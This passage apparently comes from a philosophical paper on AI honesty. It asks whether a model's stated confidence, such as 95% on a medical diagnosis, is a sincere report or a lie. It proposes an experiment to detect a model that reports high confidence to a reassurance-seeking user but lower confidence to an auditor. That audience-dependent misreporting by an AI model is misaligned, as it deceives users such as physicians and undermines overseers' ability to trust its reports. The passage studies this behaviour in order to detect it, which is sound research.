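Miao and Ungar describe a model that reports 95% confidence in a diagnosis to a physician but is right about such diagnoses only 40% of the time. That report misleads the physician whatever is happening inside the model. Keeling and Street cite a distinction by Amanda Askell and colleagues between honesty as giving accurate information and honesty as being truthful about one's own internal state. The 95% figure fails the first standard, but whether it fails the second depends on the model's credence.

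If the credence is 0.95, the statement is sincere and the model is mistaken about the diagnosis. If it is 0.55, the statement misreports the model's state. If there are several credence-like states, the 95% may correctly report one of them but leave out another that matters more to the physician. If there are none, the model has nothing to misreport, and any complaint about honesty should be directed at the people who present its figures as its confidence. Under the considered-report rule, a considered report settles what the credence is, so a model could never lie about its confidence in one. This is awkward for the rule because people plainly can.

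A model can also misreport its confidence without lying, just as people can misjudge how sure they are. A misreport is a lie only if the model has access to its lower confidence when it answers, and reports 95% because of the effect this will have. An experimenter could test for this by telling the model in one conversation that the user wants reassurance, and in another that an auditor will penalise inaccurate confidence. Neither remark is evidence about the diagnosis. If the model reports 95% to the user and 55% to the auditor, while the thresholds at which it answers stay the same, that would be good evidence of dishonesty, because it could have given the user the lower figure. If it reports 95% to both, a habit of speech or an error about its own confidence is more likely.

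The gaps reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* aren't evidence of deception, because a model that states 90% confidence after every answer will look fairly well calibrated on easy questions and very overconfident on MMLU-Pro.

The distinction matters for training because the two kinds of honesty can require different numbers. Suppose the model's credence in Keller is 0.55, but it is right about such claims only 40% of the time. Developers who reward accurate confidence will teach it to say 40%. If it still chooses as if the probability were 0.55, it will be stating an accurate number but misreporting its own confidence.
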